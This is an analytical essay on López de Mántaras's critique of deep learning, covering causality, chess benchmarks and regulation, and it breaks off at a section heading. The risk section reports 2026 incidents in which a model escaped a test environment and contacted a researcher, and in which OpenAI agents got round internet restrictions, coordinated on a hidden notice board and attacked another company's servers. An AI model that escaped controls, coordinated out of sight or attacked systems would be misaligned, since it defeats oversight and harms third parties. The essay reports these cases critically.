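# Ramon López de Mántaras's critique of deep learning and case for hybrid symbolic AI

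## Who López de Mántaras is and how his view developed from 2016 to 2026

Ramon López de Mántaras is a Spanish computer scientist who founded and formerly directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of Spain's national research council, the CSIC. The Catalan journal Terminàlia describes him as one of the pioneers of artificial intelligence (AI) in Catalonia and Spain. Since about 2016 he has argued, mostly in articles and talks for general readers, that deep learning alone cannot produce a machine with general intelligence. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting numerical connection weights until the network's errors on example data are small. Most of the well-known AI of the past decade uses it, including the language models that answer questions and write text. López de Mántaras wants to combine deep learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning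 in hybrid, or "neuro-symbolic", systems, and he thinks a machine needs a body to learn how the world works.

### Career

López de Mántaras started in AI in 1975, when he recalls it being an academic niche with no companies, according to Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026), adapted from his interview with ComputerWorld. The CV attached to his January 2026 lecture, *És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* ("Is Artificial Intelligence Really Intelligent?"), lists a doctorate in physics from Toulouse, a master's degree in computer science from Berkeley and a second doctorate, in computer science, from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. He has written more than 300 scientific papers and edited the journal *AI Communications*. He has won awards from the American and European AI associations and, in 2018, Spain's national research prize for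 mathematics and information technology.

Much of his research belongs to the tradition he now wants to bring back to the centre of the field. He is known for case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution. The past cases are stored explicitly, so a person can inspect them. He has also worked on pattern recognition and machine learning, so he has first-hand experience of data-driven methods. His research extends to music as well. The International Computer Music Association gave him a prize in 1997, and in 2015 researchers at the IIIA had a humanoid robot learn which finger positions produced which notes on a virtual keyboard. He currently works on cause-and-effect relations and transfer learning, in which a machine reuses in one task what it has learned in another.

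### The concepts he works with

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols, such as facts and rules, and reasons by operating on them. The oldest example is the syllogism, which López de Mántaras (2024) traces back to Aristotle in *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* ("100 things to know about artificial intelligence"). If all B are C and all A are B, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for, so a machine can draw the conclusion from the form alone. Programmers build symbolic systems from the top down, starting with an abstract description of part of the world, usually in a language derived from mathematical logic. The program then searches for a solution within that description. The first such programs proved simple theorems and played chess, which require no contact with the surroundings.

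Neural networks work from the bottom up. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the basic unit, an artificial neuron that multiplies each of its inputs x₁ to xₙ by a weight and outputs 1 if the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Modern networks replace the sharp threshold with other functions but keep the weighted sum.

*El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* ("The New Clothes of Artificial Intelligence"; López de Mántaras, 2020) uses pictures of cats and dogs to explain how a neural network is trained. The network's weights start at random values. Given a picture of a cat, it assigns 70 per cent confidence to "dog" and 30 per cent to "cat". The correct output was 100 per cent "cat", so an algorithm passes the error back from the last layer to the first and changes the weights slightly. The weights settle after a very large number of repetitions.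 The method was already old when it became famous. It needed large image collections and fast computers, and a team at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton had both in 2012.

His argument depends mainly on the distinction between specific and general AI. A specific AI is competent at a particular task, while general AI would have the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. A person who plays chess can use what they know to learn checkers in minutes, but a classic chess program cannot play checkers at all. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made a different distinction, between weak AI, which only simulates aspects of a mind, and strong AI, which would be a mind. López de Mántaras keeps the two distinctions separate, writing that strong AI would have to be general but that a machine could be general without being a mind.

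In the 2024 book, López de Mántaras describes general AI without a mind as AI able to carry out a wide range of very different tasks. This definition has become awkward for him because a single language model now translates, writes software and does mathematics, with no separate program for each. He still classes every existing system as specific, but to defend this he has to rely on his claim that these models lack common-sense knowledge and understanding, rather than on the number of tasks they can do.

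### The physical symbol system hypothesis

These distinctions rest on a hypothesis that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, put forward in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They said that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." López de Mántaras explains the hypothesis most fully in an essay for *The Future of AI*, an OpenMind book from the Spanish bank BBVA. Such a system consists of symbols that combine into larger structures, as atoms combine into molecules, and processes that create, change, store and compare them. The symbols are physical because electronic circuits carry them in a computer and nerve cells carry them in a person. The hypothesis applies equally to both.

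The word "sufficient" in the hypothesis implies that a properly programmed computer could be generally intelligent, while "necessary" implies that anything generally intelligent, including people, must be a physical symbol system. López de Mántaras writes that the hypothesis should be "neither accepted nor rejected a priori" and defines AI as the science that tests it on digital computers.

López de Mántaras reads the hypothesis broadly enough to include neural networks. In 2020 he said that they also process symbols, although the symbols are spread over the whole network and nobody can point to them. If so, the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer symbolic AI to deep learning, and his case for hybrids has to rest on other grounds. The hypothesis is also hard to refute. A single generally intelligent computer would show that processing symbols is sufficient for general intelligence, but repeated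 failures would not show that it is insufficient, because the next program might succeed.

He is open to this idea but also agrees with Searle, its best-known critic. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written rules for turning Chinese characters into other Chinese characters. The answers look like a fluent speaker's, but the person understands no Chinese. Many AI researchers reject the argument. López de Mántaras thinks that time has proved Searle right, and that Google Translate understands its texts no better than the room does. He sees no contradiction with Newell and Simon, because they never said that a machine must handle its symbols by form alone. In his opinion, symbols could acquire meaning from a body that senses and acts.

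### From the first articles to the hybrid programme, 2016 to 2019

In August 2016 he published "El valor de la experiencia para los robots" ("The value of experience for robots") in *Investigación y Ciencia*, the Spanish edition of *Scientific American*. His 2017 BBVA interview, *Artificial intelligence is not around the corner*, contains an early version of his critique of deep learning. He called Google Translate "pure statistics" and therefore fragile. He also described a vision system that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat because the internet is full of photographs of children with bats.

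In the interview, López de Mántaras also predicted that general question-and-answer with deep semantic exchange would be possible, but only after decades. He said a machine could hold what one might call an intelligent conversation within a narrow field such as banking, but not once the customer strayed from that field. This was a fair description of what machines could do in 2017, but ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, could talk about banking and almost anything else. Whether the exchange is "deep" in the sense he meant is a separate question, and his later texts focus almost entirely on it. In *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2024), his slides for a CSIC talk in July of that year, he grants that ChatGPT produces plausible text but denies that it understands any of it.

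Two essays from the following period share whole passages but differ on which research matters most. In *Towards artificial intelligence*, submitted to the journal *Mètode* in December 2017, López de Mántaras (2018) expected the most important research to keep depending on massive amounts of data. He also called for modules that explain a system's results and methods to verify software in risky uses such as driverless cars. The corresponding sentence in the BBVA OpenMind essay, whose latest references date from 2018, gives first place to hybrid systems that combine reasoning from knowledge with deep learning. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering a different question, since the *Mètode* passage comes under a heading about the short-term future. In both essays he says that general AI would require perception, representation, reasoning, action and learning in one system,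 and in the OpenMind essay he adds that nobody knows how to integrate them.

### From limitation to wrong direction, 2020 to 2026

The July 2020 article is sharper in tone. Its title comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, with deep learning as the new suit and AI as the emperor, who is still naked. López de Mántaras attributed the distance to general AI to the approach the field had taken, rather than to a few details or insufficient computing power. He proposed defining present-day AI as the discipline of giving machines skills without the ability to understand, adapting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". He still defended general AI as a goal, both to understand what intelligence is and to build better applications, but admitted that he could not imagine what advances it would take or say whether it would ever be possible.

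López de Mántaras (2022) again presents hybrids as the most important line of research in *Intel·ligència artificial*, an article for a Catalan technology journal. He is moderately hopeful, writing that systems that do several tasks very well might be feasible in the medium term and would very possibly combine learning from data with reasoning in logic-based languages. But he sees no sign of a solution to the problem of common sense in the short or medium term.

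In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, López de Mántaras discussed language models in *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence*, an article in Barcelona City Council's magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis*. Some researchers said that common sense was already emerging in these models. He answered that nobody could be sure, because the models are too complex and opaque to inspect, but he thought that predicting the next word would never produce common sense, however many parameters the models had. His prediction is less cautious than his point about opacity. If the models are too opaque to inspect, inspection can neither confirm nor rule out common sense, so any judgment has to rest on how they behave.

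By July 2024 López de Mántaras had dropped this caution. He wrote on a slide that generative AI is not the road to general AI, "todo lo contrario" (quite the opposite), but did not explain there why it would be the opposite. He came closer to giving a reason in the 2026 interview. As Forgenex reports it, he considers the AI of more than four years ago cognitively more interesting. He thinks researchers have abandoned classical methods that achieved a great deal at much lower cost, and that the dominant large providers do not want to change. He also says generative AI uses energy equal to 5 or 10 per cent of a large country's consumption, a figure given without a source in the published version. These claims about money, attention and power would explain why a well-funded line of research might deprive a better one of resources, but they do not show that generative AI cannot lead to general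 AI. For that he still relies on his older arguments about understanding.

His attitude to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal also seems to have shifted. In 2020 he urged the field not to give up on it, but in 2026 he wanted to integrate generative AI with classical AI to solve specific problems "instead of seeking an AGI". The published text is an adaptation, so the emphasis may not be entirely his.

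Other parts of his case have hardly changed. The example of a child who must pull a toy by its string and cannot push it appears in 2020, and the string also appears in the earlier OpenMind essay and the later CSIC slides. The OpenMind essay ends with Carl Sagan, Gabriel García Márquez and a remark that sixty years are a moment on the cosmic scale. The first chapter of the 2024 book ends the same way, but with seventy years. In an April 2025 podcast, according to a source list by the Spanish innovation foundation Cotec (2026), he stressed that people should not forget that AI is software. The abstract for his January 2026 lecture repeats Dennett's phrase, the need for a body and the claim that the designers prefer rhetoric to understanding. This consistency is to his credit if he is right about the obstacle, but it also means that he has applied sentences first written about programs for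 Go and image recognition to language models with little change. The 2023 essay still says that each AI can perform only a single task effectively, and it names generative AI among its examples.

### Risk and regulation

Throughout this period, López de Mántaras has held that superintelligence is highly improbable and that the idea distracts from harm that is already happening. He gives two reasons why it is improbable. The first is that general AI is far away because nobody has solved common sense. The second is that the brain is vastly more complex than any artificial network, which leaves out, for example, the glial cells that regulate neurons and communicate with one another. The second reason holds only under his definition in the OpenMind essay, where the "singularity", the point at which machines far surpass people, depends on replicas of the brain. No current system is such a replica,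 but a machine might surpass people by some other route.

He has also been dismissive of those who disagree. In 2017 he told BBVA that none of the people selling the idea of human obsolescence were experts in AI. If he meant everyone who takes superintelligence seriously, he was wrong. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had written on whether to fear superintelligent robots in the same August 2016 issue as López de Mántaras's own article on robots. By 2020 López de Mántaras was respectfully summarising Russell's proposal that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they ask before acting and allow people to switch them off. But he placed this in a future that might never come, and ended the article by discussing the present, in which people hand more and more decisions to "stupid" machines.

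López de Mántaras's main concern about the risks of AI is that people trust machines beyond their competence. Judges use programs that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, police use face recognition, and employers screen applicants with software trained on a history of hiring white men. The 2023 essay also suggests that apocalyptic talk may serve the interests of those who spread it, and lists the "excessive power" of a few technology companies among the real dangers. The year before, he had said that the problem is Dr Frankenstein and not the monster, meaning people rather than machines.

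His first large attempt at a remedy was the Barcelona Declaration of 2017, a statement by several experts on the proper development and use of AI in Europe. He and the AI researcher Luc Steels published it in *AI Communications* in December 2018. Prudence is one of its principles, and in 2020 he accused those who deploy face recognition of lacking it completely. He also agrees with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that no machine should make fully autonomous decisions, or give advice, on matters that call for human wisdom and values.

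Over the decade his demands have grown from rules for particular products to rules for the companies themselves. In 2017 he wanted to ban programs that trade shares within milliseconds. In the OpenMind essay he calls for a right to own and control one's personal data, and for a ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks it is almost impossible for a machine to tell a surrendering soldier from one about to attack, or to judge whether force is proportionate, as such weapons would have to do. Even if a machine could do it, he writes, delegating the decision to kill would be indecent. In 2022 he asked for algorithms to be certified, much as food and medicines are. In his 2024 slides he complains that the European Union's AI Act does not mention lethal autonomous weapons; the Act excludes purely military systems from its scope. By 2026 he wanted governments to break up the large technology companies.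 He accused the EU of yielding to their lobbyists by delaying the Act until 2027, and said that even firms with an ethical image, such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, practise "ethic washing".

### Harm without understanding

He argues that because these machines understand nothing, the catastrophe people fear is improbable. This inference is open to an objection based on his own examples. If a program with no understanding can wrongly keep a person in prison, another might do harm on a very large scale. It would need enough skill, access to other computers and the freedom to act, and none of these requires comprehension in Dennett's sense.

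Two events in 2026 support the objection. In the spring, Anthropic's model Mythos escaped a test environment that had seemed secure. According to El Español (2026), it found weaknesses in the environment, reached the internet and emailed one of the company's researchers to say so. Anthropic had challenged the model to escape, so the episode is better evidence that it could escape than that it would try to uninvited. The second case is more troubling in that respect. Sacristán (2026), in *¿Va a matarnos a todos la inteligencia artificial?*, a newsletter sceptical of the industry's promises, describes a group of 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that got round restrictions on internet access, coordinated through thousands of messages on a hidden notice board and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Agents are programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision.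 In *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"* (Mayo, 2026), Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told the news agency EFE that the debate about human extinction concerns these agents, not the generative AI that people had grown used to. Most of López de Mántaras's criticism is directed at generative AI.

His side would most likely reply with the reasoning behind the remark about Dr Frankenstein. In 2023 he wrote that AI has no intentions and never will, that people are the moral agents, and that the more sophisticated a system is, the more responsibility its makers bear. Spanish academics applied this reasoning to the hacks in September 2026. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, three AI experts call talk of extinction a smokescreen, ask that the attacks be treated as "cybercrimes", and demand that developers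 be held directly liable by law.

Liability determines who should pay for damage and gives companies a reason to be careful, but it does not by itself limit how much damage an agent could do before anyone stopped it. A company can be fully responsible for a system it has failed to control. Weizenbaum's rule against fully autonomous decisions goes further because, applied strictly, it would require human approval for any action by such agents that could hurt people, whether or not superintelligence is ever likely.

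## His claim that deep learning matches patterns without generalising or understanding

López de Mántaras holds that deep learning only finds statistical patterns in data. He concludes that a network fails on cases unlike its training examples, and that it understands nothing even when it succeeds. Tests can refute the first claim, but it is much less clear what could refute the second. Most of his arguments concern performance, and several have become weaker since he first made them.

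### How a network learns from its errors

His example of a network that labels a cat as 70 per cent "dog" and 30 per cent "cat" illustrates a method called backpropagation. The correct outputs are 0 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", so the first output is 0.7 too high and the other 0.7 too low. With the error measure most commonly used for classification, these differences are the signals that the algorithm sends backwards. Each weight leading to an output then changes by

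−(learning rate) × (error signal) × (activity of the neuron that feeds the connection).

If the learning rate is 0.01 and a neuron with activity 0.5 feeds both outputs, its weight towards "dog" falls by 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0035, and its weight towards "cat" rises by the same amount. The algorithm then uses the connecting weights to work out how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the error, and repeats this back to the first layer.

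Nothing in this procedure refers to cats. The network receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. López de Mántaras points out that a network might give the right answer because of a ball that often lay beside the cats in its training pictures. But we cannot infer what a trained network can do from the simplicity of the training rule, because training favours whatever reduces the error. That may be a memorised pattern or a method that works on new cases, and only tests can show which the network has learned.

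### Data, labels and altered images

In 2020 López de Mántaras objected that a person can learn to recognise a category from a few examples, while a network needs millions. People also had to label the training pictures, and nobody can label everything. Language models have removed most of the need for labels because they train by predicting the next word of a text, which the text itself supplies. They still need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so he remains right about the quantity of data.

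Once trained, though, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 5 + 5 is 11. GPT-4 got 38.6 per cent of the sums right without examples and 88.4 per cent with 16 worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. GPT-4 had already been through vast training, but a person who learns base 9 also draws on years of schooling.

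He was also right to question early headlines about image recognition. In 2015 a newspaper announced that computers had overtaken people. López de Mántaras found that the program could give five answers for each picture and was marked correct if any of them was right. Its first answer was wrong 18 per cent of the time. The human error rate of 5 per cent came from a single person.

His best-known example of fragility is an image of a school bus that a network labels correctly, but labels as an ostrich after a distortion invisible to people. The example comes from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. López de Mántaras says the distortion changes a few pixels, but the original alters many pixels very slightly. Training adjusts a network's weights, whereas this attack keeps the weights fixed and uses an algorithm to adjust the pixels in whichever direction raises the score for "ostrich".

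Adding altered pictures to the training data makes a network harder to fool with similar distortions but does not make it immune. The network's labelling of a bus as an ostrich is good evidence that networks and people identify a bus by different features. It is weaker evidence that networks cannot generalise, because the same network correctly labels many ordinary pictures that were not in its training data.

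Models that take both pictures and text also make mistakes when a familiar picture is visibly changed. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers altered the starting position of a chess game and asked five models to count the pieces. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were right less than 10 per cent of the time. Three models that reason step by step before answering, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better but still poorly, each exceeding 26 per cent. Most likely, the models gave the usual number of pieces instead of counting those in the picture, much as López de Mántaras would expect.

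### Forgetting and transfer

In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, he also discusses catastrophic forgetting. If a network learns to play Go and then trains on pictures of cats and dogs, it loses its ability to play Go. Both tasks use the same weights, and the later training adjusts them to reduce errors on the pictures, with no penalty for getting worse at Go. He calls this forgetting "powerful proof" that such systems do not learn anything in the human sense.

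That conclusion is too strong. The network had learned Go before it lost it, just as a person who loses a language after a stroke had once learned it. Engineers can avoid much of the loss by mixing tasks during training, which is how language models learn translation, programming and arithmetic together. His complaint applies better to what happens after training. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it retains new information only in its prompt or in notes it can consult. This falls short of the lifelong learning he asks for. But he is wrong to say, in the 2023 essay for Barcelona City Council's magazine, that these systems cannot relate new learning to old. GPT-4 could use the base-9 examples only because it could already add.

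He makes a similar argument from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself and adjusting the value of its moves according to the result of each game. He stresses that it needed a separate network for each game, trained from scratch, and could not carry anything over even from chess to shogi. But its designers chose to start from scratch each time, so they did not test whether transfer would have worked.

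His own group had already shown in research published in 2015 that transfer could work. They taught one robot to balance a double inverted pendulum, two jointed rods standing on end, and passed what it had learned to a second robot that was learning to walk. The second robot learned significantly faster than it would have without this help. In 2020 he still called results in the field incipient. Language models have since made transfer routine, because training on general text prepares a single network for many tasks without separate training for each.

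### The swapped chess pieces

His argument about rare cases has held up better. Each unusual situation is improbable, but there are so many that together they may outnumber the common ones. Training data contain almost none of this "long tail", so he expects a network to fail badly when such a situation arises. More data would cover more of the tail but never all of it. His argument therefore depends on whether a network can apply a general rule to a case it has not met. Chess is a convenient test of this because its rules are exact.

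In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras relies mainly on a chess test of this kind, which uses pairs of tasks that need the same reasoning. One task resembles material that was probably in the model's training data, and the other, called counterfactual, probably does not. GPT-4 had to judge whether an opening was legal. According to the slides, it was right 90 per cent of the time under normal rules and 54 per cent of the time when knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

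In the opening on the slides, White moves a pawn from e2 to e4 and later moves the piece on f1 to e2. That piece is normally a bishop, which can legally move one square diagonally to e2 because the pawn has left it empty. After the swap, the piece on f1 is a knight. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, so from f1 it can reach only d2, e3, g3 or h2. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can therefore work out that the move to e2 is illegal.

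The figures come from Wu and colleagues, and the slides round them. When the prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step, it scored 87.8 per cent under the normal rules and 53.6 per cent under the new ones. Otherwise it scored 73.8 and 50.0 per cent. Each of the 400 openings was legal under only one set of rules, half under the normal rules and half under the new ones. If GPT-4 had ignored the swap, it would have scored about 12 per cent. It scored near 50, so it was not just applying the normal rules, but it could not apply the new ones either. It had taken in the change, because it named the new starting squares correctly every time.

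Chess was one of eleven tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of them with step-by-step prompting.

| Task | Changed condition | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program prints | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
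| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

GPT-4 did worse in every changed condition, but it kept most of its ability in logic. It was also better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which fits the argument about rare cases. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". They warned that some changed tasks may be inherently harder, and that people might also do worse with little time. López de Mántaras drew a much firmer conclusion, presenting the test as the answer to whether models recite or reason. He illustrated it with chess, where GPT-4 had fallen almost to chance.

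### What newer models do

This study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had trouble with number bases. In a small test in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), two later models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved every problem regardless of the base.

Language models have had more trouble with chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were familiar, each occurring at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. Another third came from ten random legal moves by each side, and the rest had pieces placed on the board at random. Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2 per cent of the familiar positions and 51.6 per cent of those with randomly placed pieces. Claude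 Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2 and 72.0 per cent respectively, although some of its errors were in notation, not chess.

This is the best recent evidence for López de Mántaras's view. The rules are the same in every position, so a system that had mastered them should not break them more often because the board looks strange. But both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at moderate length, its average loss per move in the scattered positions fell by 65 per cent, to 299 hundredths of a pawn. It still played badly in these positions, compared with a loss of only 12 in familiar ones. The researchers emphasise that the ratio between the two losses grew from about 16 to 25, but the difference shrank from roughly 795 to 287, so in absolute terms reasoning helped most in the least familiar positions.

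Another test that critics of language models often cite has held up less well. In 2024, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with newly written clauses, which at first produced almost the same drop. Some of these clauses could reasonably be thought relevant, such as a note that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had really been worth two. When such clauses were removed, the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points for both GPT-4o and newer models, so the original test may have measured ambiguity more than weak reasoning. The rerun has its own weakness, because a language model chose which clauses to remove and kept only 117 of 945 questions.

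Models still have trouble with long chains of consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, what would follow from open-ended hypothetical changes to the world. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. Together, the newer tests contradict his 2023 statement that these systems have "practically no capacity for generalising or reasoning". They support the more modest claim that models are less reliable on tasks further from what is common in their training data.

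### Juan and the cash machine

In 2020 López de Mántaras proposed a test of everyday inference. Juan has no cash. It is Friday, and after dinner he takes his card to the only cash machine in his village, which is broken and swallows the card. On the way home he meets a friend, and they go to the bar for a beer. They have more than one, and Juan comes home rather merry.

Any reader can fill in what the story leaves out. The card is a bank card, Juan got no money, and he can't get the card back until Monday. His friend must have paid for the beer, or the owners of the bar knew Juan and gave him credit. López de Mántaras wrote that no existing language system could make these inferences. Language models now make them routinely, including from previously unpublished stories.

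Juan's story has been public since 2020, so a model could answer questions about it correctly from memory. A simple way to check is to change a detail. If the machine keeps Juan's card on a Tuesday, he can probably go to the bank the next morning, but a model that had only memorised the original would still answer Monday.

He used the story to argue that a system with semantic understanding should be able to infer unstated facts, and he treated existing systems' failure to do so as a sign that they lacked such understanding. Models no longer fail in this way, so anyone who still denies that they understand needs a different argument. Their success does not prove understanding, though, since they might reach the same answers in some other way.

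### Discoveries

López de Mántaras later applied a stricter test, whether AI can make discoveries on its own. According to the Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Physical AI and Common Sense*, an undated report of one of his talks, current AI cannot do this or form hypotheses from direct experience, and can only extrapolate from earlier data. The wording is the foundation's, but his 2024 slides include an example that fits it. Two papers in *Nature* in December 2023 reported that AI had found more than 2.2 million new materials and that an automated laboratory had made 41 of them. Critics replied that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest already known, and that a sample of 250 compounds was mostly junk. López de Mántaras blamed such errors on discovery without understanding.

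Mathematics is a stricter test, because a computer can often check a result exactly. Also in December 2023, *Nature* published *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), which describes a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch. A language model writes programs, a separate program scores their results, and the best ones go back to the model for improvement. One of the problems amounts to finding the most cards that can be laid out without a set in a version of the card game SET where each card has eight attributes instead of four. The largest known collection had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. Its successor, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

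These are discoveries by any ordinary standard. López de Mántaras could reply that the systems recombined known techniques and so were still extrapolating. But human mathematicians do this too, and if extrapolation includes these results, being able only to extrapolate does not limit AI much. The words "on its own" give him a better defence, because people chose the problems and decided how to score the answers. The results also do not show whether AI can form hypotheses from direct experience, since mathematics does not require such experience.

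### Competence without comprehension

López de Mántaras can accept all these results and still say that the machines understand nothing, because in 2020 he defined present-day AI as skill without understanding, based on Dennett's "competence without comprehension". Evidence cannot refute a definition, and under this one each new achievement counts only as another skill.

Dennett separated competence from comprehension less sharply. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he applied the phrase to natural selection as well as to computers, and argued that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences. On this view, a wide enough range of flexible skills would amount to some understanding. López de Mántaras cites the book in his 2023 essay for Barcelona City Council's magazine, but writes there that AI systems have "absolutely no understanding" of what they recognise or write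 about.

López de Mántaras used Juan's story and the swapped chess pieces as evidence that models lack understanding, so success on such tests should count as evidence that they have some. By this standard, GPT-4 understood little about the altered chess game, and later models understand more in many fields but still break the rules on strange boards. What happens inside a network could also be evidence of understanding. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which models trained only on text formed internal representations of colour and size that plausibly mirror the real world, although their own results suggest that models do not fully learn to reason with such structures.

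He could instead follow Searle and hold that no performance would be enough to show understanding, because a program without contact with the world attaches no meaning to its symbols. That position is consistent, but it does not predict which tasks a machine will fail. He defines general AI by the range of tasks a system can do and accepts that it could exist without a mind, so the position cannot show that generative AI will never become general AI.

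## Common sense, cause and effect, and the need for a body

López de Mántaras argues that AI lacks the common sense that general intelligence needs. In his account, common sense depends on knowing what causes what, and people learn about causes by acting on the world with their bodies. He also claims that symbols mean nothing to a machine without a body. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a machine might learn about causes without a body, or have a body and still understand nothing.

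### What common sense consists of

Common-sense knowledge is the everyday knowledge that people gain from experience. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, López de Mántaras gives examples such as knowing that water flows downwards and that a glass fits in a cupboard but not the reverse. In 2020 he added that children soon learn which situations make their parents angry, so they can reason about other people's minds as well as about objects. He thinks people handle millions of such facts without effort. Machines lack this knowledge, which he says is why AI mastered chess and some medical diagnosis before it could make sense of an ordinary room.

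Many of these facts are easy to put into words, and language models now answer questions about them correctly. His argument is stronger for knowledge that people use in seeing and moving. In a talk reported by the Bankinter Innovation Foundation, he said that a traditional robot would need special programming, or training on similar cases, to recognise that water on the floor is dangerous. A robot connected to a language model could get that fact from the model, but it would still have to notice the water and keep its balance.

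Common sense includes knowledge of cause and effect, such as knowing that pulling a string moves the toy tied to it. A child who has only noticed that the string and the toy move together does not yet know whether to pull or push. The child needs a causal model, which represents what would change if someone acted, as well as what tends to occur together.

### The cock and the sunrise

In his OpenMind essay, López de Mántaras claims that deep learning can learn "symmetrical mathematical functions" but not asymmetrical relations, so it cannot tell that the sunrise makes the cock crow and not the other way round. He repeated the claim in July 2023, after the release of GPT-4, in his essay for Barcelona City Council's magazine.

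Taken literally, the claim is wrong. A function of two inputs is symmetrical if swapping them doesn't change the result, and a neural network can learn both symmetrical functions, such as addition, and asymmetrical ones, such as subtraction. He probably meant correlations, which the 2023 version mentions specifically. The correlation between crowing and sunrise is the same in either order, so it doesn't show which causes the other.

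A sounder argument comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose work López de Mántaras cites. In a public lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (1996), Pearl used the fact that a cock's crow does not cause the sunrise as an example of a simple fact that is hard to turn into an equation. In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pearl (2019) explains the difficulty using fire and smoke. A model in which fire produces smoke can fit exactly the same observations as one in which smoke produces fire, even though putting out the fire stops the smoke and clearing the smoke does not stop the fire.

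Suppose someone checks 1,000 times whether the sun is rising and whether a cock is crowing. The chance of sunrise at any check is 0.1. The cock crows with probability 0.9 if the sun is rising and 0.1 if it is not. On average, the checks come out like this:

| | Crowing | No crowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunrise | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No sunrise | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

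If sunrise causes crowing, the three probabilities produce this table directly. But a model in which crowing causes sunrise produces the same table. In that model, the cock crows with probability 0.18, and the sun rises with probability 90/180 = 0.5 after a crow and 10/820 ≈ 0.012 after silence. More observations of the same kind would make the numbers more precise but would not favour either model.

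The two models disagree about what happens if someone makes the cock crow. Pearl writes this action as do(crow). To calculate its effect, he removes whatever normally determines the crowing, sets the crowing to "yes" and leaves the rest of the model alone:

- If sunrise causes crowing, P(sunrise | do(crow)) = P(sunrise) = 0.1.
- If crowing causes sunrise, P(sunrise | do(crow)) = P(sunrise | crow) = 0.5.

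Anyone who woke the rooster at random hours would soon find out which model was right. Recording the times of crowing and sunrise would help less, since roosters often crow before dawn.

The example also shows why asymmetry is the wrong test. The probability of crowing given sunrise is 0.9, while the probability of sunrise given crowing is 0.5. A network can learn this asymmetrical relation by learning both numbers, but both causal models predict the same two numbers.

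Observations are not always this uninformative. With more variables, a causal diagram usually implies that some of them are independent once others are known, and data can refute it. If the diagram is right, observations can even predict the effect of an action that nobody has taken. In one of Pearl's examples, the season influences both the rain and whether a garden sprinkler is on, and both make the ground slippery. Seeing the sprinkler on suggests a dry season and therefore no rain, but turning it on reveals nothing about the season. The effect of turning it on is

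P(slippery | do(sprinkler on)) = Σ P(slippery | sprinkler on, season) × P(season),

where the sum runs over the seasons. Every term on the right can come from watching. The observer does need to know that the season influences the sprinkler, and this knowledge has to come from somewhere. Acting is one source, but Pearl's mathematics does not require the one who calculates to be the one who acts.

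### Causes described in text

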